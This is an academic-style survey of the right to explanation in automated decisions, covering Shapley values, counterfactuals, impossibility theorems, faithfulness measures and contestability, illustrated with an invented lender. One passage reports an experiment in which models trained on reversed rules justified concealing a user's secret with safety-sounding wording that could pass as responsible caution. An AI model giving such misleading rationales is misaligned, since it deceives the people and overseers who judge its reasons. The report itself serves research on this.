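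In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) likewise see no good reason to single out automated decisions. They argue that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

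The complaint about singling out machines is a fairly weak objection to Vredenburgh, because her argument covers any institution with this kind of power. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials, without any computer, prosecute a man and never tell him the charge. The scrutiny is also not entirely new in lending, because US lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if an employee made the decision alone. As for the missing reasons, somebody at the lender decided to let the model use loan history, and a customer or regulator can ask that person to defend the choice. If nobody can defend it, the request has exposed a real failing at the lender.

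Cost is a more serious problem, because people who can't afford an expert may be unable to use an explanation detailed enough to include what a simple one may leave out. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a high-level description of the rules and free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document was missing.

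A general description of how a system works can be enough to expose a bad rule. An Australian system for detecting welfare debts calculated them as if people earned their income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files. But a description of the rules would not help an applicant whose file contains a stranger's late payments, because the rule against late payments would look sensible.

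Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that explanations can serve self-advocacy only if they are true and can be independently checked. In some decisions, nobody can state the criteria in advance, and the decision maker has to discover them. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full explanations in these cases would make decisions worse, whether people or AI systems make them. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation, though legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular cases. Lending may be one of these areas, because an algorithm learns its criteria from old loan records. But using a readable model on such data often loses little accuracy, which weakens the argument in that case.

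### A second model that can be wrong

Rudin argues for readable models partly because post hoc explanations of opaque models can be wrong. Many of these explanations are simplified models of the original. If one matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which. Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well.

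The loan example shows how such an error could hurt someone. Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret but publishes the applicant's Shapley values, and another customer reads them as a scorecard that starts at 70 and subtracts 12 for low income, 14 for high credit use and 6 for late payments. This scorecard matches the lender's decision for seven of the eight possible applicants. The exception is someone whose only problem is a low income. The scorecard gives her 58 points, a refusal, so she might never apply, even though the real model gives her 62 and would grant the loan.

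*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) goes further, arguing that post hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that has no formal relationship to the model. This claim is too strong, since exact Shapley values follow mathematically from the model's outputs, and anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running it. Rudin's argument works best against explanations that people use to predict other cases, as the customer with the low income did.

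Leonelli also thinks that Rudin's remedy is out of date wherever organisations rely on large language models, because a decision tree cannot replace one. The paper proposes letting the language model read documents but leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each fact or outcome depends on others. Experts would draw up the network in advance. For a benefit claim, it would include the claimant's employment, income, residency and contribution record, and the claimant could challenge individual links between them.

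This keeps part of Rudin's principle, since the reasoning would be open to inspection. But the facts extracted from the documents would still depend on the opaque language model, and Leonelli describes the translation from text into the network's variables as unsolved. The objection is also weak against Rudin in ordinary consumer lending, because a lender whose data are already in a table does not need a language model to score them.

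### Reasons that justify the decision

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue that a rule can be easy to understand and still be bad. They distinguish between models whose rules people cannot understand and models whose rules people can follow but find baffling. Simplifying the model solves only the first problem. The invented lender's combination penalty, for example, is easy to understand but may still be unjustified. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how the developers built the model and why they made their choices.

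Górski bases a similar view on a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the *context of justification* is the grounds that support it. A scientist may get an idea from a dream but has to defend it with evidence, just as a judge has to defend a ruling on legal grounds. Górski places model explanations in the context of discovery and thinks that a customer refused by a bank needs a justification. Sending her a list of weights would be a "regulatory fiction", because the bank would comply with the law without giving her anything she could use.

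Górski draws on guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board to set out what a justification should contain. The organisation should tell people which categories of data it used and why they are relevant. It should also explain how it built any profile, including the statistics behind it, and how it used the profile in the decision. It does not have to disclose the model's inner workings. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) also emphasises why a decision is correct. It argues that understanding this serves fairness, trust and contestation better than openness about how an algorithm works.

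An organisation could give good reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Górski notes that US courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, where there was a separate rationale for the decision. Even if that rationale fully justified a sentence, the defendant wouldn't know whether the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score, or whether the score was wrong.

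### When the account is false

Nguyen and colleagues would still count such a rationale as an account, because they think a forum, like a court or an ombudsman, judges the explanation it receives, even if that explanation is post hoc.

Post hoc reasons can still be true, however. A judge may write down her reasons only after making up her mind, yet sincerely accept them and apply them in the next case. It is much harder to defend judging a decision by reasons that are untrue. Suppose the lender's letter tells the applicant that it refused her because of her late payments. An ombudsman who sees only the letter might decide that late payments are a fair ground for refusal and close the case. But without the late payments she would have scored 44 instead of 38, and the lender would still have refused her. The ombudsman would have approved a refusal based on late payments, which was not the decision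 the lender made, and would not have examined the penalty for combining low income with high credit use.

A false account can be useful if the ombudsman has the power to investigate. By naming late payments, the lender has committed itself to a claim that the ombudsman can test. The ombudsman could ask the lender to rerun her file without the late payments, or to produce the records of other customers who paid late. Customers whose only problem was late payments scored 64 and got their loans, so late payments alone cannot be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues' argument therefore applies to accounts that a forum can test, but testing them requires access to the model or to other decisions. A forum that has only the letter can hold the lender accountable for something it did not do.

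Their own experiments show that the wording of a rationale can mislead. They trained versions of three language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, and other versions on the same rules reversed. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, an AI assistant discovers that its user is keeping a secret from a partner, such as an addiction, and must decide whether to reveal it. Models trained on the reversed rules justified concealment as a way to protect the user or avoid bad consequences, sometimes using safety language such as "setting boundaries". A reader who judged only the wording could mistake this for responsible caution.

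But the researchers mainly wanted to trace the rationales back to the training data. A rationale can help with this even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its choice, because a recurring style of excuse is evidence of what the developers trained the model on. The same rationale could help a forum question the developer about the training but mislead the forum about the individual decision.

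### Reliability, audit and appeal

When a bank manager gives reasons for refusing a loan, nobody checks them against what happened in her brain. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* whether demands for explainable AI apply a double standard. They concluded that some proposals hold machines to a higher standard than people, whose decisions are often opaque too. They thought explanations for algorithms should take the same form as the everyday reasons people give for their actions.

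Psychologists have long known that the reasons people give for their own choices can be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

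In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed over the photograph that the person had rejected. People didn't notice most of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had chosen the face in front of them, sometimes citing details that only the rejected photograph contained.

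These choices show that people can explain their reasons sincerely and fluently and still be mistaken. But the choices were quick and had nothing at stake, so they don't prove that a loan officer working through a written checklist misreports her reasons.

If human reasons are this unreliable, perhaps institutions should rely on tests of a model's accuracy instead. Huang and Grote explain why this could work. Developers can test a model on cases whose outcomes they already know. If there are enough of these cases and future cases resemble them, the results show how often the model will be right, even if nobody understands how it works. Experts do the testing, and the public relies on it much as it relies on science.

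Taylor would also examine the social effects of a system's decisions. If the decisions consistently favour the rich, for example, that is reason enough to act, however the model reached them. When automated grades replaced many British school exams in 2020, students from underperforming schools received lower grades, and those results were enough to cause a public outcry.

But the value of test results depends on the outcome that developers choose to predict, so someone has to ask what the model predicts and why. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs to stand for health needs. A model could predict costs very accurately and still fail patients who need a lot of care but have received little, and its accuracy score would not reveal the problem.

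Good average performance also doesn't help an applicant whose own file is wrong. An appeal might, but Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process does little for people who can't tell whether they should appeal. An explanation, in turn, can't get a refusal overturned if there is no way to appeal. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people also need evidence. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still can't verify it, test alternatives or produce counter-evidence. Stewart identifies five ways that attempts to contest decisions fail, and finds that most accountability measures address only opacity.

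Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. The loan applicant could ask what would happen if the lender removed somebody else's late payments from her record. She would learn that her score would rise to 44, which would not be enough to get her the loan.

Institutions don't simply take people's reasons on trust, which also weakens the charge of a double standard. US discrimination law, as Vredenburgh describes it, relies on statistical patterns because employers' motives are hard to see. One warning sign is that a protected group is hired at 80% or less of the rate of the group with the highest rate. The employer then has to justify its hiring practice. The stocking and photograph experiments are a good argument for checking both people and machines this way, but not for dropping the demand for reasons.

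There are also legitimate reasons to treat a model differently from a manager. A flaw in a widely used scoring model can affect an applicant at many lenders, while a manager's bad habit affects only her own customers. Vredenburgh therefore thinks people would need personalised explanations less if banks had to use several different scoring models. A model is also easier to test, because a lender can rerun it on altered files. Taylor cites Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argue that automated systems should be more transparent than humans.

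*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests changing the role of AI so that people can still explain decisions made with the help of an opaque system. It recommends avoiding uses in which AI largely replaces human decision making and people only check its outputs. This is attractive, but it relies on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson questioned. An employee who has seen an applicant's low score may sincerely say she refused the application because of the applicant's debts, without noticing how much the score influenced her.

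### How explanations can weaken accountability

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can shift responsibility away from the companies that design decision systems. Some of it may shift to the software, because people tend to blame others according to the reasons they acted on, and a system that appears to give reasons may seem blameworthy. Responsibility may also shift to the person being assessed. If a lender tells an applicant to reduce her credit use and clear her late payments, and she hasn't managed it a year later, a second refusal looks like her own fault, even though the lender chose the cut-off and penalties.

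A company could encourage this deliberately, because it decides what information to give people. Lima and colleagues point to US employment law, under which victims of intentional discrimination bear the burden of proof. Explanations may seem to help victims prove their case, while leaving that work to people who neither control nor understand the system.

The evidence for such a shift is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, but that research concerns algorithms in general. A direct test would compare reactions to the same decision with and without an explanation. Courts could still hold the company liable whatever the public thinks. Lima and colleagues argue, however, that laws that conflict with public opinion may provoke a backlash and discourage the use of beneficial systems.

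Some critics argue that explanations shift blame from the company to the people who receive them. They propose preferring readable models, keeping records of the whole process from commissioning to audit, and imposing binding regulation. Records and regulation would keep attention on the company. Readable models might not, because an applicant can see from a simple scorecard what she should have done differently, just as plainly as she can from an explanation. If the critics are right about explanations, readable models could also shift blame to her.

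In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue that conflicting interests undermine explanations. A developer debugging a model wants to find out what is wrong with it, but a company explaining itself to someone who may sue has an interest in looking good. Explanation methods can give several defensible answers about the same decision, and no single correct answer exists that would prove the company wrong, so it can pick the one that suits it.

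The invented lender could do this without reporting any false numbers, because income drops out of the Shapley values if the baseline is another customer with a low income. A lender that expected to be sued over its treatment of poorer customers would have an obvious motive to choose that baseline.

Regulators could limit this freedom by fixing the method and the baseline before any dispute arises. If they required a problem-free baseline, every lender with this formula would have to report 12 points for income. Regulators would also have to decide how to group related features and how many reasons lenders should give. Even then, the explanation would not show the penalty for combining low income with high credit use. Bordt and colleagues think other mechanisms often serve the law's aims better. For instance, a supervisor who can inspect the formula and run the model doesn't need to rely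 on the lender's choice of baseline.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. One is whether people have a claim to know the reasons for a decision when knowing them would not change the result. Another is how much accuracy a lender should give up to make its decisions understandable. Someone who regards a loan as an ordinary commercial product will probably ask less of the lender than someone who regards access to credit as an entitlement. Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures in high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements if people cannot learn how to meet the rules, but would allow more abstract explanations for benefits. The dispute over the double standard is also partly about values, because experiments can show that people misreport their reasons but not whether machines should meet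 a higher standard.

Evidence could settle more of the dispute than the philosophical arguments suggest. Vredenburgh's claim that explanations are necessary would be weaker if people who received them were no better at correcting mistakes than people who had only an appeals process and a free adviser. Karlan and Kugelberg would have to reconsider if explanations regularly revealed bad decisions that audits had missed, because their case depends on such decisions being rare. Experiments could also test whether explanations shift blame, and supervisors could check whether the baselines lenders choose favour the lender more than the alternatives would. Whether a given type of explanation could reveal a particular fault, even in principle, is a mathematical question.

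## What mathematical analysis shows explanations can establish

People who read an explanation usually want to draw further conclusions from it, for example that a higher income would help or that a refusal was a mistake. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that some of these conclusions don't follow, even when every number in the explanation is correct.

### What attributions reveal about similar cases

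Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*, the same idea as SHAP's local accuracy: Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where the last term is the model's average output for a background group.
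- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include two that behave differently near the person's data, with differences elsewhere that offset this. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, and uses some rule to get a yes or no from the attributions. The rule's *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of answering yes among the models for which yes is correct. Its *specificity* is its lowest chance of answering no among the models for which no is correct. The theorem states that

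specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing "yes" at random 70% of the time, without using the attributions, gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. No rule based on the attributions can do better than this kind of guessing on this measure.

A small example shows why. Suppose a lender gives 5, 10, 20 and 25 points for monthly incomes of £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and £4,000, and its background group has equal numbers of people at each level. The average is 15 points, so someone who earns £2,000 gets an attribution of −5 for income. Between £2,000 and £3,000, the points might rise steadily, or they might dip to 4 at £2,300 before climbing to 20. The attribution is −5 either way, but an extra £300 a month would help her under the steady curve and hurt her under the dipping one. A rule that sees only the −5 has to treat both models alike. (If some people in the background group earned £2,300,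 the dipping curve could keep the same average by giving more points at another income.)

The theorem concerns the worst case across many possible models, so it doesn't show that the −5 is wrong, and someone who knows more about the model can learn more from the attribution. If the applicant knew that the points rose in a straight line with income, she could work out that each extra £100 would gain her one point, because earning £500 less than average loses her 5. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they give the slope at her exact income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding precisely what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant cases. Here, a single run at £2,300 would distinguish the two curves, but the applicant would need access to the model.

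Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend this kind of analysis to other methods. They start with all the models in a class that give the person the same output, then keep only those that also give the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions for a random sample of other people.

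| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a limit on steepness | functions with limits on both steepness and how quickly it changes |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth, functions with limited steepness |

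The proofs for trees rely on the fact that a very deep tree can put each person in a sample into a tiny group of their own, and so give those people any predictions while still producing the original explanation. A tree of limited depth has too few groups to do this for a large enough sample. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth, because it settles the outcome for everyone who satisfies its rule. The closest possible counterfactual is also informative, because everyone nearer to the person than that counterfactual must get the same decision as she did.

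The loan example shows that what a reader can learn from an explanation depends on what they already know about the model. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender starts at 70, subtracts points for each problem and may subtract more when low income and high credit use occur together. She can then work out from the Shapley values of −12, −14 and −6 that someone whose only problem is late payments scores 64. But she can't tell whether a low income alone would lead to a refusal. If the model could combine the three features in any way, she couldn't tell the outcome for the person with late payments either.

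Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with further information, such as how stable the model's outputs are. Their result for SHAP also holds for additive models built from unlimited trees. SHAP gives the height of each feature's curve at one person's value, relative to the average, while someone reading the model itself can see the whole curve. A model trained on real loans may be much smoother than the ones in the proofs, so an explanation that is uninformative in this strict sense may still be a reasonable guide. Günther and colleagues see less of a problem when developers use explanations to explore data or debug code.

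### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Even a faithful explanation may not answer the applicant's question, and researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues examine three common measures. All three use a score s that counts in favour of the output being explained. For a refusal, s could be the number of points the applicant lost.

- *Infidelity* tests whether the attributions predict what happens when the inputs change. For a change c, it is the average of (φ·c − [s(x) − s(x − c)])², where φ·c is the predicted fall in s. Lower is better.
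- *Sufficiency* is the score of the full input minus the score of the selected features alone: s(x) − s(selected only). Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the score of the full input minus the score with the selected features removed: s(x) − s(selected removed). Higher is better.

A second hypothetical lender subtracts 20 points for having defaulted on debt, however many times, and 12 for having a low income. An applicant with a low income has defaulted on both a credit card and a phone contract, so she loses 32 points. The "card" explanation attributes 20 points to the card default, none to the phone default and 12 to income. The "income" explanation attributes 12 points to income and none to either default. To measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, we select the feature with the largest attribution in each explanation.

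| Measure | "Card" explanation | "Income" explanation | More faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, correcting one feature at a time | 133 | 0 | income |
| Infidelity, clearing both defaults together | 0 | 400 | card |
| Sufficiency | 12 | 20 | card |
| Comprehensiveness | 0 | 12 | income |

The card default alone would lose her 20 of the 32 points, so it does well on sufficiency. But she would still have the phone default if the card default were cleared, so clearing it would gain her no points, and it fails on comprehensiveness. The two versions of infidelity give different results for the same reason.

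Shanklin and colleagues use one four-feature model and three explanations of a single output to prove that the measures can disagree. One explanation ranks first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. But the measures don't always disagree. For the first lender's applicant, who scored 38, credit use is the best single feature by both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

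They think the measures disagree because an explanation's claim is ambiguous. "The card default was the main reason" could mean that the default was enough to cost her most of the points, or that she would have kept them without it. Anyone who measures faithfulness should therefore state which cases they compare, what model response would support the explanation, and how they combine the results. They should justify these choices by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that govern it.

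For US adverse action notices, these considerations support a comparison near the cut-off but don't settle how to treat joint penalties. An auditor can use the proposal to make a lender defend its choice of measure, but may find several choices defensible.

### Errors near a person and errors about her

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether the applicant can get her refusal reversed using a faithful explanation that reveals something odd about the model. They judge a decision by the lender's own aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay but can't know in advance who will, so it approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above a threshold τ.

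If p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with features x, the correct decision on those features is to approve when p(x) > τ. The lender decides using a model's estimate of p and the features in its records, and either could be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
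|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | the lender refused someone who would have repaid, or approved someone who wouldn't | neglected overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | the decision is not the one her true features warrant | predictive multiplicity, wrong feature values |
| Somewhere contestability | the model makes a wrong decision for her or someone similar | counterfactuals or Anchors, with sound intuitions |
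| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model estimates the wrong probability for her or someone similar | LIME, with sound intuitions |

The intuitions are rules of thumb, for example that very similar people should get the same decision. In one test on German credit records, a model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a loan of 1,382. If the difference of 38 marks shouldn't matter, the model must be wrong about one of the two requests. But the mistake could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. (The model was a deliberately overfitted decision tree that was right 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so a lender would have little reason to use it.)

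Freiesleben and colleagues give counterexamples with a single feature x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment is x, and the lender approves people whose estimated probability is above 0.5. Its model estimates the probability as 2x up to the midpoint and 2 − 2x after it. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused, while someone at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and is wrongly approved. A counterfactual would reveal the sudden change from refusal to approval between them, but the person at 0.2 still has no good case for a loan.

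LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. At 0.6, it would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although a higher x makes repayment more likely. So if LIME fits the model closely enough, at least one of the model's estimates near 0.6 must be wrong, even though the model correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

Anchors can conflict with the intuition that certain facts are enough to justify a loan. Suppose that, among people similar to an applicant, the model refuses 95% of those who satisfy an anchor. If more than 5% of all the similar people satisfy both the anchor and the conditions that should guarantee a loan, the model must have wrongly refused at least one of them, though not necessarily the applicant.

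These proofs assume that the intuitions are correct, which favours the explanations. They also cover only a few intuitions and methods, though Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion for others. Whether an error near the applicant helps her depends on what she is asking for. A refusal that depends on 38 marks could meet the modest standard that Huang and Grote set for starting a review. Freiesleben and colleagues instead ask what would justify reversing the decision, and point out that most models make errors somewhere.

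### Evidence that can overturn a decision

One kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept for reversal is *predictive multiplicity*, which means that equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a lender repeats the training 100 times with different choices, and 30 of the resulting models approve an applicant while 70 refuse her. If her recorded features are right and the lender has no reason to prefer any of the models, then

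P(a randomly chosen model is wrong about her) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = 30%

If the right decision is to refuse her, the 30 models that approve her are wrong. Otherwise, the 70 that refuse her are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong.

The 30% applies to the choice of model, before the applicant knows what it decided. It doesn't mean that a refusal she has already received has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because if she should be refused, only the models that approve her are wrong. Nor does unanimous refusal prove that the models are right, since they all learned from the same data. A split is a good reason to review a case, because it shows that the outcome depended on arbitrary choices. Such a review will probably help borderline applicants most. For example, an applicant whose only problem is high credit use now scores 60 and is refused. A model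 that subtracted 9 points for high credit use instead of 10 would approve that applicant, but would still refuse the woman who scored 38.

The applicant has a more direct argument if the model used *wrong feature values*. If the model decides correctly when it has the right data, and correcting her data changes the decision, then the original decision was wrong. The lender could dispute the first condition only by questioning its own model, though the applicant still has to prove that the data are wrong.

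Suppose a credit agency has merged a stranger's card into the applicant's file. The card is close to its limit and its owner has often paid late, so it accounts for both the high credit use and the late payments on her file. Her income really is low. Once the file is corrected, she scores 70 − 8 = 62 and gets the loan.

The earlier explanations would all still be accurate, including the one that said she would have got the loan with low credit use and no late payments. But if she has a card of her own, she may take that explanation as advice to pay off her balance. The mention of late payments might make her suspicious, but she wouldn't learn from it where they came from. If she disputed only the late payments, the lender could truthfully reply that it would have refused her anyway.

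If she could see the list of accounts behind these features, she would notice a card she had never owned, and removing it would correct both features. She could not find this error from the list of reasons.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion with an invented applicant, Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank gave Aisha a counterfactual in which she needed a ratio below a certain figure, she could discover the mistake by calculating that hers was already lower. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual, and asking her to check the record would be easier.

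*Neglected overruling evidence* concerns facts that the model never considered. For example, the applicant might have a signed contract for a much better job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a lender should take such evidence into account because, if its probabilities are accurate, using more information can never increase the expected number of wrong decisions:

E[errors using X and E] ≤ E[errors using X alone]

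Here X stands for the model's features and E for the extra evidence. A lender can always ignore the extra evidence, so the best use of it can't be worse than not having it.

This is correct if the threshold is 50%, but at other thresholds new evidence can increase the number of errors. Suppose a lender requires a probability of repayment above 92%, and 95 out of 100 similar applicants would repay. It approves all of them and makes 5 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 who will certainly repay and 50 of whom 45 will. The second group's probability is only 90%, so the lender now refuses them and makes 45 mistakes. These still cost the lender less than the original 5, because a threshold of 92% implies that one bad loan is as costly as 11.5 missed good ones. The argument for considering new evidence therefore still holds if we weigh errors by their cost to the lender.

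The result also holds only on average, so it doesn't show that a particular document should reverse a particular refusal. The lender has no model that includes the job contract, and the applicant has to persuade someone that the contract makes her likely enough to repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data-protection law may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. They admit that training several models, responding to extra evidence and giving people access to a model could be costly for lenders, and that access might reveal trade secrets.

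### Letting people question the model

Counterfactuals are better at revealing discrimination than at revealing mistakes in the data. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have got an interview had she been white, she has strong grounds to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote think people should be able to use such a counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got them the interview. The employer should not have used race at all, whatever else could have changed the outcome.

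Ruling out discrimination can take many counterfactuals. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking race and sex separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no features that an employer must not use, there are 7 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. If the employer chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, it can leave out those that would reveal discrimination.

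A generally accurate model can also rely on a pattern that doesn't apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. A counterfactual about his diet could help him argue that the prediction is wrong, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why it matters.

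Because of these problems, Huang and Grote want people to be able to ask the model their own questions, up to a limit. The person affected often knows which facts are unusual in her case, and the organisation could no longer choose all the counterfactuals. The limit is necessary because answers can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. Someone who knew the general form of the invented lender's formula could work out the rest from five scores.

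If the number of questions is limited, people also need to choose them well. They could start with the explanations they find most plausible, or spread their questions over different kinds of features. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a summary of the features that affect the model's output most on average, and help from a case worker who knows the law and has seen similar cases. Counterfactuals would then cost much more than the automatic statements lenders might hope to send, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

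Questions are also more useful once people have seen their data. Without seeing hers, the applicant with the merged file might use up her allowance of questions asking about a higher income or a smaller loan. If she had already found the stranger's card, she could learn with one question that removing it would raise her score to 62.

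## Tests of whether explanations match the model

Anyone who has the invented lender's formula can use it to check an explanation of the applicant's score. With a large neural network, nobody can read the reason for an output directly from the model. Researchers therefore either look for signs that an explanation is unrelated to the network, or run experiments in which they already know part of the true reason and check whether the explanation includes it.

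### Scrambling the model

If an explanation describes a model, it should change when the model loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took networks that classify images, replaced the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the saliency maps each time. Maps based on plain gradients changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same even when the whole network was random.

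In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks could then only memorise the labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

The equivalent test for the invented lender would replace every penalty in its formula with a random number. If its software still printed "high credit use" as the main reason for every refusal, the reasons could not have come from the formula.

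Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized, and the attributions kept a similar ranking by size, regardless of sign. But their signs changed so much that a correlation including them fell to zero almost at once. An analyst who looked only at the picture could have missed the change in signs.

The choice of pictures also affects the result. If a photograph shows a single bird, a good method and an edge detector may both outline the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper accepts that a useful map must depend on the model, but argues that these tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation.

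Randomisation tests can detect a method whose output doesn't depend on the model, but passing one is weak evidence that a method describes the model correctly. A method that added up the weights and printed the total would also pass, because the total would change when the weights were randomised.

### When methods disagree

Analysts can also compare several explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

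Nearly all the interviewees thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

For the loan applicant, the top two features by Shapley value are credit use and income with a problem-free baseline, and credit use and late payments with a low-income baseline. The lists share one of two features, so their agreement is 0.5. LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives the same top two as the first list, so their agreement is 1, although LIME gives income −16 instead of −12.

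Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on eight kinds of model and four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

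This is awkward for a lender that has to name two reasons in a letter. But the disagreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong, or even that one is. Both sets of Shapley values above are correct, and they differ because they compare the applicant with different people. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since several methods can share a flaw. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that misleading explanations can make a discriminating model appear not to discriminate.

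### Networks with a known answer

To find out which explanation is right, researchers need a model whose workings they know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each with a single known behaviour. One added up weighted features, like a scorecard. In another, some features cancelled the effect of others. A medical model might similarly ignore a normal temperature reading because the patient had just taken a drug that lowers fever. The table gives the average squared difference between the expected attributions and those each method produced, so lower is better.

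| Method | Weighted sum | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | All conditions must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method in the table was accurate for the weighted sum. Integrated gradients was also accurate in two of the harder tests, but had about three times the error of Shapley sampling when one feature cancelled another. The cancellation pushed the gradients inside the network to zero, so the method gave both features an attribution of zero.

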